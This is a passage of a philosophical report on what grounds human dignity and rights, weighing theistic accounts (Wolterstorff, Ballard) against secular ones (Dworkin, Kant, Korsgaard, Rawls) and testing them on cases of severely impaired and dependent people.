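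### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. The philosopher Jordan Wessling put a similar question to Wolterstorff in 2014. Either God must seek friendship with every human being, or he could have chosen not to, and Wessling argues that both answers raise problems.

Suppose God must seek friendship with human beings. He does not have to seek friendship with lizards, so some fact about human beings must explain the difference. As Wollen reconstructs the argument, the natural explanation is that every human being has the potential to be God's friend, in this life or the next. But if this potential is so valuable that God must respond to it, it seems valuable enough to give people dignity by itself, so God's offer of friendship would add nothing to the explanation of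 their dignity.

If God was free not to seek friendship with every human being, he could have created the same people and wanted friendship with all of them except newborn babies or people with Alzheimer's disease. On Wolterstorff's account, the people he excluded would not have had the worth that supports human rights. Yet most people who believe in human dignity think that a baby would have it whatever God had decided, and that torturing a baby for fun is necessarily wrong.

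Wolterstorff can partly answer on each side. If God's love is free, it may still be permanent, just as a faithful husband could have married someone else and yet will never leave his wife. The four people in our cases would then not be at risk of losing their worth. But the account would still imply that they would have lacked it if God had chosen differently. How much this matters depends on whether an account has to protect people only in the actual world or in every possible one.

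Even if God's love is necessary, the fact that ensures it need not be the source of worth. A couple might feel bound to adopt a child because she has no home, but it is the adoption that makes her their daughter. Similarly, the potential for friendship might be God's reason to honour human beings, while the honour gives them worth. The comparison assumes that worth is a status someone can confer, like being a daughter. Someone who thinks worth is more like health or intelligence, which no announcement can create, will not accept it.

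Endicott (2010), in *What Human Rights Are There–if Any–and Why?*, develops the same difficulty from within Christian belief. He asks whether God's love gives people worth or only implies that they have it, and he suspects the latter. In his view, God made human beings so that he "cannot but love us", and God's reason for loving them is itself a sufficient ground for their rights. Endicott resists reducing that reason to rationality, language or the power to act. He thinks that human worth is partly mysterious and that people can see it only imperfectly. This view avoids excluding anyone, but it gives little help to someone who looks at the man with no language and asks what worth there is to see in him.

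Vallier criticises the attachment version from the opposite side. In his view, God's love in Wolterstorff's book "floats free from human nature", because God loves each individual directly and their shared nature does not determine whether he loves them. Vallier concludes that such love cannot explain why rights are universal and unvarying. The friendship version partly answers him, because it gives God a reason in human nature for choosing human beings over crocodiles. But this moves Wolterstorff towards the side of Wessling's dilemma on which human nature explains human worth.

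The same choice separates Wolterstorff from the legal philosopher John Finnis and others in the "new natural law" school. They locate dignity in human nature, which they think people can recognise without first believing in God. Tollefsen (2021) explains in *God, New Natural Law Theory, and Human Rights* that God still matters to this theory, because a being with free choice could not exist unless God created and sustained it. On this view, the beings God creates have dignity by nature, so no further act of love is needed to give it to them. Muis agrees with Wolterstorff that God's relationship with people is the best ground for human rights, but objects to his ideas of God's love and human worth.

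Wollen tests the link to human nature with an imaginary ape called Chunky. If God can enable a severely impaired human being to be his friend after death, he could presumably do the same for an ape by gradually altering her brain. Wolterstorff might reply that she would no longer be an ape. Wollen thinks she would still be the same individual, so God would have a reason to honour her now. If so, the potential for friendship is not unique to human beings, and Wolterstorff would have to extend human worth to apes or explain why God's power to change a creature counts only for humans.

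### An answer from the incarnation

The most developed recent reply to Wessling, Ballard's *Incarnational Human Dignity* (2024), starts from the Christian belief that God the Son took on a human nature in Jesus Christ, rather than from friendship. Wolterstorff had suggested in passing that this honours everyone who shares that nature, and Ballard develops the suggestion into a theory. He argues that it is an honour because the Son chose human nature over other created natures, chose it out of love, and used it for a wholly good purpose, the redemption of the world.

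Ballard argues that God honoured all human beings by using the human nature they share to defeat evil. He compares this to an imagined episode at the signing of the Emancipation Proclamation, in which Abraham Lincoln's pen breaks and an adviser lends him another. The adviser can be proud for life that Lincoln used his pen to sign the document that frees the slaves. Impaired people have the same human nature as everyone else, so they share the honour equally, while radishes and slugs do not share it.

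Ballard imagines a rebel who resents God and does not want the honour of God taking on human nature. He compares the rebel to a fiddler who despises the Grammys but whose band wins one. The judges do not disrespect the fiddler, because they cannot honour the band without including him. Ballard argues that God likewise does not disrespect the rebel, because God cannot take on the nature of other people without taking on the rebel's.

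Ballard answers the Euthyphro question by denying that human beings had to be worthy already for God to save them. Someone may rescue a battered desk from the roadside because sanding and a new finish will make it beautiful, and God could likewise save people because of what they will become. Ballard admits that philosophers disagree about whether such potential is already valuable in itself. If it is, he says, human dignity has two sources, but this does not harm his account because both depend on God. He argues that without God, few people would reach moral greatness, and people with permanent cognitive impairments would not fulfil their human potential. He notes that Calvinists are an exception among Christians because they hold that Christ's saving work is meant only for a chosen few, so not everyone would have the potential for glory.

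Ballard explains better than Wolterstorff why God would have a reason to honour people who are not yet worthy, but Ballard's examples still face Redmond's objection. The adviser who lent the pen has gained a distinction, but nobody owes him more respect as a person than before, and his claims not to be killed or starved have not changed. Vallier's objection that the incarnation might not have happened also applies.

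### What God's love requires for the four cases

On Wolterstorff's account, all four people have the same worth, whether they have a family, like the disabled woman, or no one, like the man. He rejects theories that cannot include infants, people with dementia, people with severe impairments from birth and people in permanent comas. If God loves people permanently, their worth also does not change because of a famine or a shift in public opinion.

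If the staff neglect the man, they wrong God on the attachment version. On the friendship version they also wrong the man, but only if he is someone God could have as a friend. The retired worker plainly meets this condition, and the infant probably will. The two disabled adults may never be capable of friendship with God in this life, so the friendship version includes them only if God gives them the ability after death. Wolterstorff therefore needs an afterlife to include them, as Vallier needed an immaterial soul. Wolterstorff describes a relationship that requires no abilities, which is true of attachment but only partly true of friendship.

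Wolterstorff thinks we owe people more than leaving them alone. In a passage that Wollen quotes, he writes that all human beings have a right to a degree of medical and nursing care "that no animal has a right to". In the 2008 lecture he also draws on John Chrysostom, a Christian preacher who told his audience in Antioch in about 388 that failing to share with the poor is theft. "Need alone is this poor man's worthiness," Chrysostom said, and he told the rich not to ask whether the man deserved help. Wolterstorff takes this to mean that the poor have a natural right to what they need to live. On that reading, the disabled man has a claim to food and care even though he can't repay it.

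Endicott doubts that such claims follow simply from being human, because they depend on need and on who can help. A wealthy person who can help only one of many destitute people does not wrong the others by choosing one. If he helps none, he acts unjustly but may not have violated any particular person's right. Endicott accepts that some rights to welfare belong to every human being in the right conditions. A rich state that could care for everyone who needs it may therefore owe care to the disabled man in particular. In a poor country during a famine, others must still not treat him as worth less, but his equal worth does not guarantee him food.

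### Whether bestowed worth is intrinsic

Worth that consists in God's love is relational, so it is not intrinsic in Moore's strict sense. Wolterstorff calls the rights that rest on this worth natural because no human law, promise or other act conferred them. A parliament therefore cannot repeal them.

Even if bestowed worth is final value, it cannot support rights unless God's love makes human beings the kind of thing that people can wrong. Wolterstorff admits that attachment does not do this, and people could already wrong the monarch's friends before he chose them. A believer could accept this criticism and hold that human beings have moral status for some other reason, while God's love makes wronging them worse. The account would then strengthen the protection of people who contribute nothing, but it would no longer explain why anyone owes them protection.

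### What it offers people who do not believe in God

If God loves everyone, the disabled man has worth whether or not his neighbours believe in God. An atheist who starves him would wrong him as much as a believer would, but on this account the atheist has no way to explain why it is wrong. Vallier suggests that when someone you love values a thing, you may have a reason to value it too, so people who love God have a reason to love those whom God loves. People who do not love God do not have that reason.

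Wolterstorff allows that people can affirm everyone's dignity without being able to account for it. He worries about what would happen if much of the population were in this position for a long time, particularly whether people would still recognise the rights of the severely impaired. He also thinks that no secular basis, even a sound one, would influence imagination and action as strongly as the belief that whoever wrongs a human being wrongs God. The poll on torture that Waldron cited suggests that this belief does not always have such influence.

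Endicott is more hopeful, arguing that if God loves people for what they are, everyone can see part of the reason, and "a sound explanation of the basis of human rights need not mention God". Bernstein (2009), in *Does He Pull It Off?*, thinks that the appeal to God fails and that Wolterstorff gives no adequate way of settling which rights people have. But he holds that this does not diminish the defence of justice as a matter of inherent rights, which takes up most of Wolterstorff's book. A reader without religious belief could therefore accept that rights are what respect for worth requires, and look elsewhere for the source of that worth.

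Ballard uses human dignity as evidence for God. If every human being has dignity, and some religious theory can explain this but no secular theory can, then dignity is some reason to believe in God. Someone who is surer that the disabled man matters than that God does not exist should find this worth considering. Someone who is surer that there is no God may instead give up the belief that all human beings have equal worth, or deny that this equal worth needs explaining. Ballard defends only the claim that a religious explanation succeeds, and leaves open whether every secular one fails.

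## Whether life can be sacred without God

Ballard left open whether every secular explanation of human dignity fails. Michael Perry, an American legal scholar, suspects that they all do, and Wolterstorff argues that the existing ones do. Both men also make two other claims, and readers easily run the three together:

- No secular account explains why every human being has worth.
- A religious account does explain it.
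- If belief in God declines, respect for human rights will probably decline too.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The secular and religious accounts might all fail, or people might keep respecting one another's rights for centuries without knowing why they should. The last claim also differs in kind because it predicts how people will behave.

### The argument by elimination

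Perry (2005), in *A Right to Religious Freedom?*, starts from the United Nations human rights documents. On his reading, every human being has inherent dignity, which depends on "nothing more particular than one's being a human being". He concludes that a government violates people if its reasons for a policy treat them as though they lacked dignity, and that citizens who could reasonably relieve serious, unjustified suffering but do not try also violate those who suffer. On this view, a society that neglects the disabled man because nobody will complain denies his dignity, even if no official wishes him harm.

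Writing in Commonweal in 2006, Perry asked what could make it true that everyone has this dignity, and why anyone should act on it. Wolterstorff makes the question more exact by looking for a feature that no human being can lack and no other animal has. Redmond explains that this feature must also show why it is unacceptable to treat people, including those with severe cognitive impairments, in certain ways.

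Wolterstorff tests secular accounts of human worth by trying to repair them. Suppose human worth comes from the capacity to act for reasons. Chimpanzees and porpoises seem to have some of this capacity, so a defender might raise the standard to the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan of life. That excludes the animals, but it also excludes people with Alzheimer's disease. The defender can bring them back by counting anyone who has ever had the capacity, and include infants by counting anyone who will develop it. To include people with severe impairments from birth, the defender has to count anyone who belongs to a species whose properly formed members develop the capacity.

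If worth comes from belonging to a species whose members can normally act for reasons, every human being qualifies and no other animal does. But Wolterstorff thinks that belonging to such a species gives an individual little worth, and that a chimpanzee's actual ability to act for reasons is more impressive. He compares the problem to a seesaw, because each change that includes more human beings bases their worth on a less impressive feature. He thinks human rights require only a certain minimum of worth, so he does not object that some people reason better than others.

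He also considers whether human nature could be enough by itself. He imagines two neighbours with the same model of car, one that runs beautifully and one that is beyond repair. Wolterstorff would scrap the broken car however good its design, and would choose a working Ford over a BMW that cannot run. In The Immanent Frame's *Secular accounts* (2009), he accepts that other people might treasure the broken car for its design, and that they would then have a secular account that seems adequate to them. The comparison may be unfair, because a car that cannot run has lost its purpose. Someone who values human beings for their own sakes will deny that a person has a purpose to lose in the same way.

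In *Commonweal*, Perry mainly criticises John Finnis, a Catholic who wants his moral theory to stand without religious belief. Finnis argues that my well-being is not worth more than yours simply because it is mine, so it is unreasonable for me to value my own and deliberately harm yours. Perry replies that my well-being, or my child's, may be worth more to me than yours is, so harming you need not be unreasonable. Finnis could answer that mattering more to me does not make something matter more overall. Perry suggests that Finnis, as a believer, could say that my well-being is not worth more to God. But a selfish person can ask why God's valuation should count for him, just as he can ask why an impartial one should. Perry's Christian answer is that people fulfil their created nature by loving others. That gives the selfish person a reason to love others, though the reason is partly his own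 fulfilment.

Perry also considers self-interested reasons for protecting human rights. In 1993 Warren Christopher, then US Secretary of State, argued that governments with the worst human rights records also tend to promote terrorism and drive refugees across borders. Perry thinks such reasons carry less weight than people would like, and they carry almost none in the case of the disabled man, because neglecting him would not drive anyone across a border.

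If every secular candidate fails and God's love for each person meets all the conditions, the religious explanation is the only one left, provided the list of candidates is complete. Wolterstorff wrote that an adequate secular account was "impossible", then added more cautiously that it seemed unlikely, since many attempts had failed. The political theorist Simone Chambers objects in The Immanent Frame's *Do good philosophers make good citizens?* (2009) that these are different claims. The first requires a proof that no account works without God, which his book does not contain, and the second requires a close examination of existing accounts, which she finds he discusses only briefly. Wolterstorff allows that philosophy is full of "strokes of genius" and that someone may yet produce an adequate secular account.

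Eliminating the secular accounts also does nothing to establish the religious one. Redmond thinks God's desire for friendship may meet the conditions about coverage, but that Wolterstorff has given no reason to think this desire explains why mistreatment is wrong. If Redmond is right, Wolterstorff's method eliminates his own account too.

Wolterstorff's conditions may be too strict. All four people in our cases can feel pain, which readily explains why cruelty wrongs them, but this capacity fails his test because animals feel pain too. Someone who thinks that animals have some of the same claims, or that human rights rest on several features together, could reject the requirement that a single feature belong only to humans. They would still have to explain any rights that humans have and animals lack.

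### Dworkin's account of the sacred

The best-known attempt to explain sacredness without God is by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Life's Dominion*, a book mainly about abortion and euthanasia, Dworkin (1993) wanted to explain why people who deny that an early fetus has rights may still think that ending its life is a serious matter. He argues that nearly everyone regards human life as sacred, although people disagree about what respect for it requires.

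Dworkin distinguishes the intrinsic value of a life from its personal value, which is how much it matters to the person living it. He also distinguishes sacred things from things we want more of. We do not think the more human lives there are, the better, and a couple who decide not to have children waste nothing. But once a life has begun, its waste is bad in itself, much as destroying a great painting is bad even though nobody had a duty to paint it.

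According to Dworkin, we treat some things, such as species and rivers, as sacred because nature made them, and others, such as works of art, because people made them. A human life is sacred in both ways. Evolution or God produces each new human being, which Dworkin calls the natural investment in a life. The human investment includes the parents' decision to have a child, how they and their culture raise the child, and the choices by which the child later shapes his or her life. Dworkin warns against valuing people as we value paintings, for their beauty or originality, and thinks we should instead honour the activity of leading a life.

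Dworkin measures the waste of a life by how far death frustrates these investments. Suppose a newborn girl and a girl of fifteen both die in an accident, and each would otherwise have lived to eighty. Dworkin thinks most people judge the older girl's death to be worse, even though she loses sixty-five years and the baby loses eighty. The older girl had made plans and formed attachments, other people had put years of love and teaching into her life, and her death prevents most of this from coming to anything. A woman who dies at eighty has had even more invested in her life, but much of it has already borne fruit. Dworkin says a graph of how tragic death seems at each age would rise until late childhood or early adolescence, stay level until at least early middle age, and then fall.

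In our four cases, the infant's death would therefore be less of a waste than an adolescent's, because her life has only begun. The retired worker's would be less of a waste because he has already lived most of his. The disabled woman's family has put years of care into her life, and her death would cut short what they share with her. This measure gives the disabled man the least support. His parents invested in him, but they are dead, and he cannot make the plans by which most people shape their own lives. Dworkin adds that a death frustrates an investment less if the investment has already been fulfilled as far "as is anyway likely", which someone could say of a man whose abilities will never develop further.

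Dworkin writes that a seriously handicapped person's investment in his own life is "intense", as is his family's, and that those who value human investment should support social legislation that helps the person and his family to realise theirs. This argument fits someone who struggles against a disability or has a devoted family, but it hardly applies to a man who has no family and cannot form the idea of a struggle.

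The man's life has more value if natural investment counts for most. Dworkin describes people who believe that the gift of life matters infinitely more than anything a person does with it, and he says that some of them have no conventional religion but stand in awe of nature. They would see the man's death as almost as great a waste as anyone's. But the same view makes the death of an early embryo a very serious waste, which many secular readers will not accept. Dworkin also lets people weigh the two kinds of investment differently, so the man's value depends on the weights they choose.

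The disabled man's main protection comes from Dworkin's view of rights, which Dworkin separates from the question of how great a waste a death would be. People have an equal right to life, he says, so murdering a depressed, disabled and unsociable man in his eighties is as wicked as murdering anyone else. He is less definite about scarce medical resources. He notes that doctors in most countries favour younger patients, and that many also consider quality of life and value to others, though he says we might still insist on respecting everyone's interests equally. During a famine, the disabled man's life would depend on whether we did.

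Dworkin separates waste from rights, so he avoids the conclusion that killing the man would be a lesser crime. But sacredness then does not explain why the man has an equal right to life. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, distinguishes what we owe to other people from impersonal values, such as the value of an ancient redwood. Someone who cuts down the tree just to try out a chain saw fails to respect something valuable, even if he wrongs no other person. The two kinds of value can also conflict. Suppose a patient who is now brain dead had asked not to be kept alive in that state. Some people think respect for life requires doctors to continue life support anyway, against the patient's wishes and rights.

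Dworkin's account therefore fails Wolterstorff's last condition, although Dworkin did not design it to meet that condition. It explains why the man's death would be bad, but not why it would wrong him. Locke's argument from God's ownership and Wolterstorff's original account of God's love do not explain this either.

Other critics doubt that investment can make anything sacred. *Life's Dominion* left the philosopher Nicholas Everitt more convinced that the idea was indefensible, partly because of the comparison with works of art. In his review of the book (Everitt 1994), he finds it as absurd to call a fertilised egg sacred as to say that it has a right to life. A reviewer in The Independent found the idea of secular sacredness plausible but thought that "waste", "shame" and "investment" had the wrong force to express it.

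*Intrinsic Value and Investment* (1999), an article in the journal *Utilitas*, objects that if intrinsic value is a real property that things have in themselves, it cannot come from the effort someone has put into them. It also argues that this conception of value leaves Dworkin unable to distinguish sacred things from things we ought to produce more of. He needs that distinction because without it contraception would be as open to objection as abortion. The article proposes changing the conception of value so that investment can matter. In this report's terms, Dworkin could say that a life has final value because of its history, as an original painting does. But that makes the problem for the disabled man plainer, since part of his value would then depend on what other people had done for him.

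Perry criticised Dworkin in *The Idea of Human Rights* (1998) for using "sacred" in a weak sense. Believers hold that people should value a human life because it is sacred. Perry thinks that on Dworkin's account a life is sacred only because people value it so highly, which gives no reason to anyone who does not. In a 2006 article, *The Problem of Secular Sacredness*, the political theorist Ari Kohen agrees that Dworkin has not produced a secular version of the sacred that can support human rights, but rejects Perry's conclusion that the support must be religious. In a later book, Kohen looks for that support in the agreement about human dignity that people from many traditions reached in the Universal Declaration, which people of any faith or none can accept. But as Wolterstorff points out, the drafters agreed that everyone has dignity without agreeing why, so their agreement suggests that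 the belief is widely shared but does not explain why it is true.

### Whether religion grounds human rights

In an essay excerpted in Patheos' *Grounding the Dignity of Humans*, the philosopher Anat Biletzki argues that religion grounds human worth no better than secular thought does. She sees no good philosophical reason to accept the historian R. H. Tawney's claim that to believe in the infinite importance of every human being "it is necessary to believe in God". She lists secular starting points that include Aristotle's ethics, Kant's moral law, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's equal right to be free, and the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on basic human capabilities. These theories are complicated and sometimes contradict one another, but she doesn't think this makes them less profound than religious ones.

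Her list does not meet Wolterstorff's challenge, because he does not claim that secular theories are shallow. He accepts that a Kantian account adequately supports the rights of people who can act rationally. Hart's natural right similarly belongs to adults capable of choice, which the two disabled adults may not be. Her list helps these two only if at least one theory on it includes them.

Biletzki's stronger argument is that religion cannot support human rights at all. A believer treats a human being as sacred because God made that person in his image, so the final authority is God's and not the human being's. If God commands believers to violate someone's rights, they must do it. The usual example is Genesis 22, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac but stops him before he does so. Biletzki concludes that "there is no meaning to human rights under divine commandment".

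The objection is serious for someone who thinks that an action is wrong only because God forbids it, since God could presumably lift the prohibition. It works less well against Wolterstorff, who bases rights on God's permanent love for each person. He can say that a God who loves the disabled man would not order anyone to starve him, and that a believer who thinks he has heard such an order should doubt that it came from God. Still, a believer who reasons like this uses his moral convictions to judge what God could have commanded. He must already know that starving the man would be wrong, and unbelievers can know that too.

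Biletzki admits that on the secular side human dignity may be an axiom, perhaps even a dogmatic one. Her view is close to one that Wolterstorff describes, in which people keep insisting that everyone has dignity while admitting that they cannot say what gives it to some human beings. Such an axiom covers the disabled man as fully as God's love does. It offers no argument to someone who rejects it, but neither does Wolterstorff's account to someone who does not believe in God. Perry still sees a difference. He argues that anyone who says the universe has no moral order must explain how every human being could also be inviolable. That is a real difficulty for people who deny that there are any moral truths, but less of one for atheists who think that some things are simply wrong, just as some things are simply true in mathematics.

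### Whether respect for rights would fade with belief

Wolterstorff does not think that the death of God implies the death of morality, and says that many atheists are highly moral. But if the religious framework erodes, he expects that the culture of rights will eventually erode too and that we will "slide back into our tribalisms". James K. A. Smith, a philosopher who admires Wolterstorff's work, quotes this prediction in The Immanent Frame's *The paucity of secularism?* He finds it hard to interpret because Wolterstorff also says he does not believe the "secularization thesis", roughly the idea that modern life makes societies less religious. Smith points out that if Wolterstorff means belief will not decline, he has nothing to worry about.

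Perry fears that liberal democracies may lose "the intellectual resources to sustain the morality of human rights". He quotes the Polish poet Czesław Miłosz, who wondered how long ideas such as the dignity of the person could survive without their religious foundation. Perry particularly criticises Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who advised defenders of human rights to stop looking for foundations. Rorty wanted them to show other societies what life is like after people abolish slavery and educate women, and to suggest that they might like the results. He accepted that nothing one could say to torturers would show that they were betraying something within themselves. Perry objects that this turns the wrong done at Auschwitz into an offence against local feelings, and he asks how well such feelings would hold up when the secret police arrive.

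Yet a sound argument would not stop the secret police either. Perry's list of twentieth-century atrocities begins with the Congo, where the forced labour system of Leopold II, the Catholic king of Belgium, killed an estimated 10 million people. Perry concedes that many believers are far from good and that many unbelievers are good. To support the prediction, he and Wolterstorff would need evidence that declining belief weakens protection. The philosophical failure of secular theories does not show this.

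Chambers's main objection is that people do not normally hold moral commitments on condition that a philosopher can prove them. She thinks Wolterstorff imagines secular people noticing that their theories leave out the severely impaired and then withdrawing protection from them. No Kantian she knows has concluded that people with severe impairments fall outside morality, and she says that Kantian ethics has no "assessment test" that people must pass. In her view, people who can no longer use their human abilities are still as human as anyone else.

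The behaviour of Kantians is good evidence against the prediction, since it shows that people can go on including the disabled man whatever their theory implies. It is weaker evidence that the theory includes him, because Kantians may treat him better than their theory requires. Chambers does not explain how a theory that bases dignity on rational action covers someone who may never have been capable of it. Wolterstorff replies that he would be glad to learn of a successful Kantian account, because he could then dismiss his worries about the future.

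Chambers's answer is most convincing about everyday conduct. A nurse doesn't need a theory of dignity to turn a patient to prevent bedsores. Theories may matter more to a committee that has to justify the cost of lifelong care to people who would rather spend the money elsewhere. If its members can say only that they have always paid for such care, they have a weak argument against stopping.

Chambers wants religious arguments to remain part of this kind of debate. She thinks human rights are stronger when people have several kinds of reasons to accept them, and that the loss of religious reasons would be severe and "perhaps even a disaster". By the same reasoning, persuading secular people that their own reasons are worthless could do harm. An unbeliever on the committee who accepted the criticism but still did not believe in God would have one less reason to vote for the man's care.

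## Worth that comes from reason and other capacities

Wolterstorff thinks secular theories leave out severely impaired people, but he accepts that a theory based on reason can explain the rights of everyone else, including many people who contribute nothing. A woman paralysed from birth may reason as well as any judge and still never earn enough to pay the nurses who feed her. Theories based on reason easily protect her, but they have far more trouble with the infant and the two disabled adults in our cases.

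### Kant on price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant looks for something whose worth does not depend on what anyone happens to want. The objects of our wants do not qualify, since a well would have no worth if nobody were ever thirsty. Nor do the wants themselves, because Kant thinks a rational being would rather be free of them. That leaves rational beings, whom Kant calls persons and regards as ends in themselves. He holds that beings without reason are "things" and have worth only as means.

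Kant argues that each person necessarily regards their own existence as an end. Every other rational being does so on the same ground, so the principle holds for all of them. He concludes that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the power to set ends and reason about how to reach them, not the human species. A passenger uses a bus driver to get home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the arrangement. Someone who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not agree to what he is doing.

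Later in the book Kant contrasts dignity with price. If something has a price, we can replace it with something else of equal value, but what has dignity "admits of no equivalent". A builder's work has a price, so if she breaks her leg, her employer can hire an equally good bricklayer, but nobody can replace the builder herself.

Dignity therefore does not depend on what a person contributes. The paralysed woman has as much dignity as the surgeon who treats her, and so does a healthy heir who has never worked. Kant would criticise the heir, since he thinks we owe it to ourselves to develop our talents, but neglecting a duty does not turn a person into a thing. Kant writes that only morality makes a rational being an end in itself, which might seem to exclude wicked people. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, answers that Kant also thought we can never be certain of anyone's basic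 moral character. Thinking that people are bad does not entitle us to treat them as mere means.

The paralysed woman needs help as well as safety. Kant says that humanity could survive if people left one another alone. But he also says that anyone who fully respects another person as an end must further that person's ends as far as possible. He calls this duty "meritorious" and does not fix how much help it requires, so her claim to nursing is less definite than her claim not to be killed. But nothing in Kant's argument allows others to discount it because she cannot repay them.

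### Korsgaard's argument from our ends to ourselves

Kant states that we regard ourselves as ends before he gives his grounds for thinking so. In a 1986 paper Korsgaard reconstructed an argument for the claim, which she has since revised. It works as follows for a woman who decides to learn the cello:

1. She takes playing the cello to be good, because a rational being cannot decide to pursue something without taking it to be good.
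2. She wants to play, but the objects of our wants are not good just because we want them, so something else must explain why she treats playing as good.
3. The explanation is that she credits herself with the power to make an end worth pursuing by rationally choosing it.
4. In doing so, she values herself as someone who can set ends.
5. Other people have the same power, so she must value them too.

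Philosophers such as Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, call this the regress argument because it traces the value of our ends back to the rational choice that value depends on.

Langton suggests that someone could accept any of these steps and refuse the next. A smoker may act rationally in buying cigarettes, given what he wants, without thinking that smoking is good. The cellist may believe that music is good whether or not she chooses it. Even if her choice makes playing good, she may claim that power for herself and deny it to other people. She also need not be valuable just because she makes other things valuable, since, as Langton points out, war can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses.

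Korsgaard now replies that she does not need a general rule about the sources of good things. She argues that valuing a person means treating that person's choices and interests as worth promoting or respecting. If the cellist thinks her project matters only because it is hers, she already values herself. This reply works well for hobbies and whims, but less well if she is drawn by something fine in the music, because then she has another reason. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025) examines a related objection by the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni. He argues that even if valuing something consists in endorsing it after reflection, it does not follow that our ability to endorse things is itself valuable.

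The last step is to show why a person cannot value only his own humanity. Korsgaard distinguishes a valuable property from a standing. Intelligence is a valuable property, so a man might take care of his own without caring about anyone else's. Citizenship is a standing that gives people the right to vote, so someone who claims a vote because he is a citizen cannot deny that other citizens have one. She thinks rational choice works like citizenship. When we treat our ends as good, we claim a right to decide what is worth pursuing, so we must grant that right to everyone who can choose rationally. On this view, forcing someone is like taking away her vote, and deceiving her is like tampering with her ballot.

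Paul Guyer, another of the critics Erkan discusses, thinks this kind of argument assumes what it needs to prove. He argues that a rational agent has to respect other people's ends only if being rational includes being moral. The comparison with citizenship has a similar gap, because citizens get their votes from a constitution, and the doubter is asking whether morality has anything like one. Still, few people can hold this doubt consistently, because a man who complains that others wronged him by lying to him claims the standing he wants to deny them.

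In *Value without regress* (2006), Jens Timmermann denies that Kant made Korsgaard's argument. On his reading, Kant only surveys the candidates for an end that everyone must accept, and does not think people are special because they confer value on what they choose. If so, Kant's claim about dignity could be true even if Korsgaard's argument fails, but it would need another defence.

Korsgaard has come to think that the value of human beings, like that of everything else, results from our own acts of valuing. Langton tests this kind of view with the case of Maria von Herbert, a correspondent of Kant's who became so depressed that she wanted nothing, not even happiness. Langton thinks it would still be good for her to be happy. Her worth raises a similar question, if it depends on her valuing herself. Korsgaard can reply that other people claim worth because of a power that Maria still has,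 so they must recognise her worth too. This reply does not cover the two disabled adults if they have never had that power.

Another of Korsgaard's arguments does include them. When we seek food, comfort or relief from pain, we treat what is good for us as good absolutely. She argues that only rational beings can make this claim, but that we do not make it only for rational beings, because it covers interests we share with other animals. Every being with a good of its own is therefore an end in itself. The disabled man can be comfortable or in pain, so he is an end in himself whether or not he can reason. However, someone might value her own comfort only because it is the comfort of a rational being, and then the argument would not extend to him. If it does extend to him, it also extends to a pig, which Korsgaard welcomes. It therefore gives him moral status but does not show that his status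 is higher than a pig's.

### The capacity to value

Some recent philosophers base human worth on the capacity to value things rather than the capacity to choose ends. Buss (2012), in *The Value of Humanity*, appeals to the capacity to appreciate the value of valuable things. A person who can see that a friendship or a landscape is worth something has this capacity even if she produces nothing, so a retired worker qualifies as fully as he did while working.

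L. Nandi Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, agrees with Kant that people's value limits what we may do to them, but denies that it is absolute. Her earlier book, *The Value of Humanity*, starts from the idea that whatever is good is good for someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, she proposes that people are good for themselves because they are able to value things, so their value does not depend on being useful to others. She also explores whether people might be valuable because they benefit one another as daughters, teachers or friends, but if that were the whole explanation, a person who has no one would have less value than a person with a family.

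Relational value of this kind can still create duties. In a review of Theunissen's book, Richard Kraut notes that the reason to help a person is no weaker because she lacks absolute value. He also reports that Theunissen claims only that the capacity in question is typical of human beings, not that every human being has it. Whether the disabled woman has it depends on what valuing involves. She may prefer her mother's voice to a stranger's. But many philosophers hold that valuing something, unlike preferring it, involves thinking of it as good or worthy, and they would want evidence that she can do that.

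### Why more reason does not give more worth

Some people reason much better than others, and some appreciate far more of what is valuable. Anyone who bases worth on a capacity therefore has to explain why people with more of that capacity don't have more worth.

John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people are equal because they have what he calls moral personality, the capacity for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice. He treats moral personality as a range property, a property that everything within a certain range has equally. A point near the centre of a circle is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge. Similarly, people whose capacities reach the required minimum all have moral personality equally, even if some have a much finer sense of justice than others.

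The American philosopher Richard Arneson objects that this does not explain why differences above the minimum should not matter. We can describe points by whether they are inside the circle, but also by how far they are from its centre. He imagines a being with very little brain power that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is lunch. If any ability to set goals were enough for full moral status, this being would have the same status as an ordinary adult. To avoid that result, a theory must set a higher minimum and explain why it belongs there.

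The political philosopher Ian Carter defends equality above the minimum by arguing that respecting people includes declining to measure how well they reason. This explains why a court shouldn't rank two competent adults by intelligence. The argument is less help to the disabled adults, because someone has to assess their reasoning to decide whether they reach the minimum.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) concerns where the minimum level of a capacity for full moral status lies. Suppose a capacity comes in degrees and full moral status begins at degree five. A being just below five would have a much lower status than a being just above it, although the two are almost alike. Several philosophers reply that the threshold is only vague, like the boundary between short and tall people, and that this does no harm. But a vague threshold also has edges, and nothing explains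 why a being just inside the uncertain area should have a different standing from one just outside it.

Physics explains why water freezes abruptly at a certain temperature, but no comparable law makes a person's worth appear at a particular level of reasoning. Nor can we set the threshold by convention, as an exam board sets a pass mark, because conventions about who counts have often been unjust.

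Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, avoids a cutoff by holding that any degree of autonomy gives some moral standing and that more autonomy gives stronger rights. On his view, clear-headed adults are unequal to one another. But if everyone with any autonomy had the same standing, Arneson's lunch-seeker would count as our equal.

The 2025 article proposes keeping thresholds but making them matter less. McMahan has described the line between beings who command respect and those who do not as more like a chasm. The article illustrates this kind of view with a being whose capacity of four gives it a moral status of four, and another whose capacity of six gives it a status of ten. It argues that the step between these two beings should be modest, since no one can say why the line belongs at five. Large differences in status should depend on how far apart beings are in capacity, not on which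 side of the line they fall.

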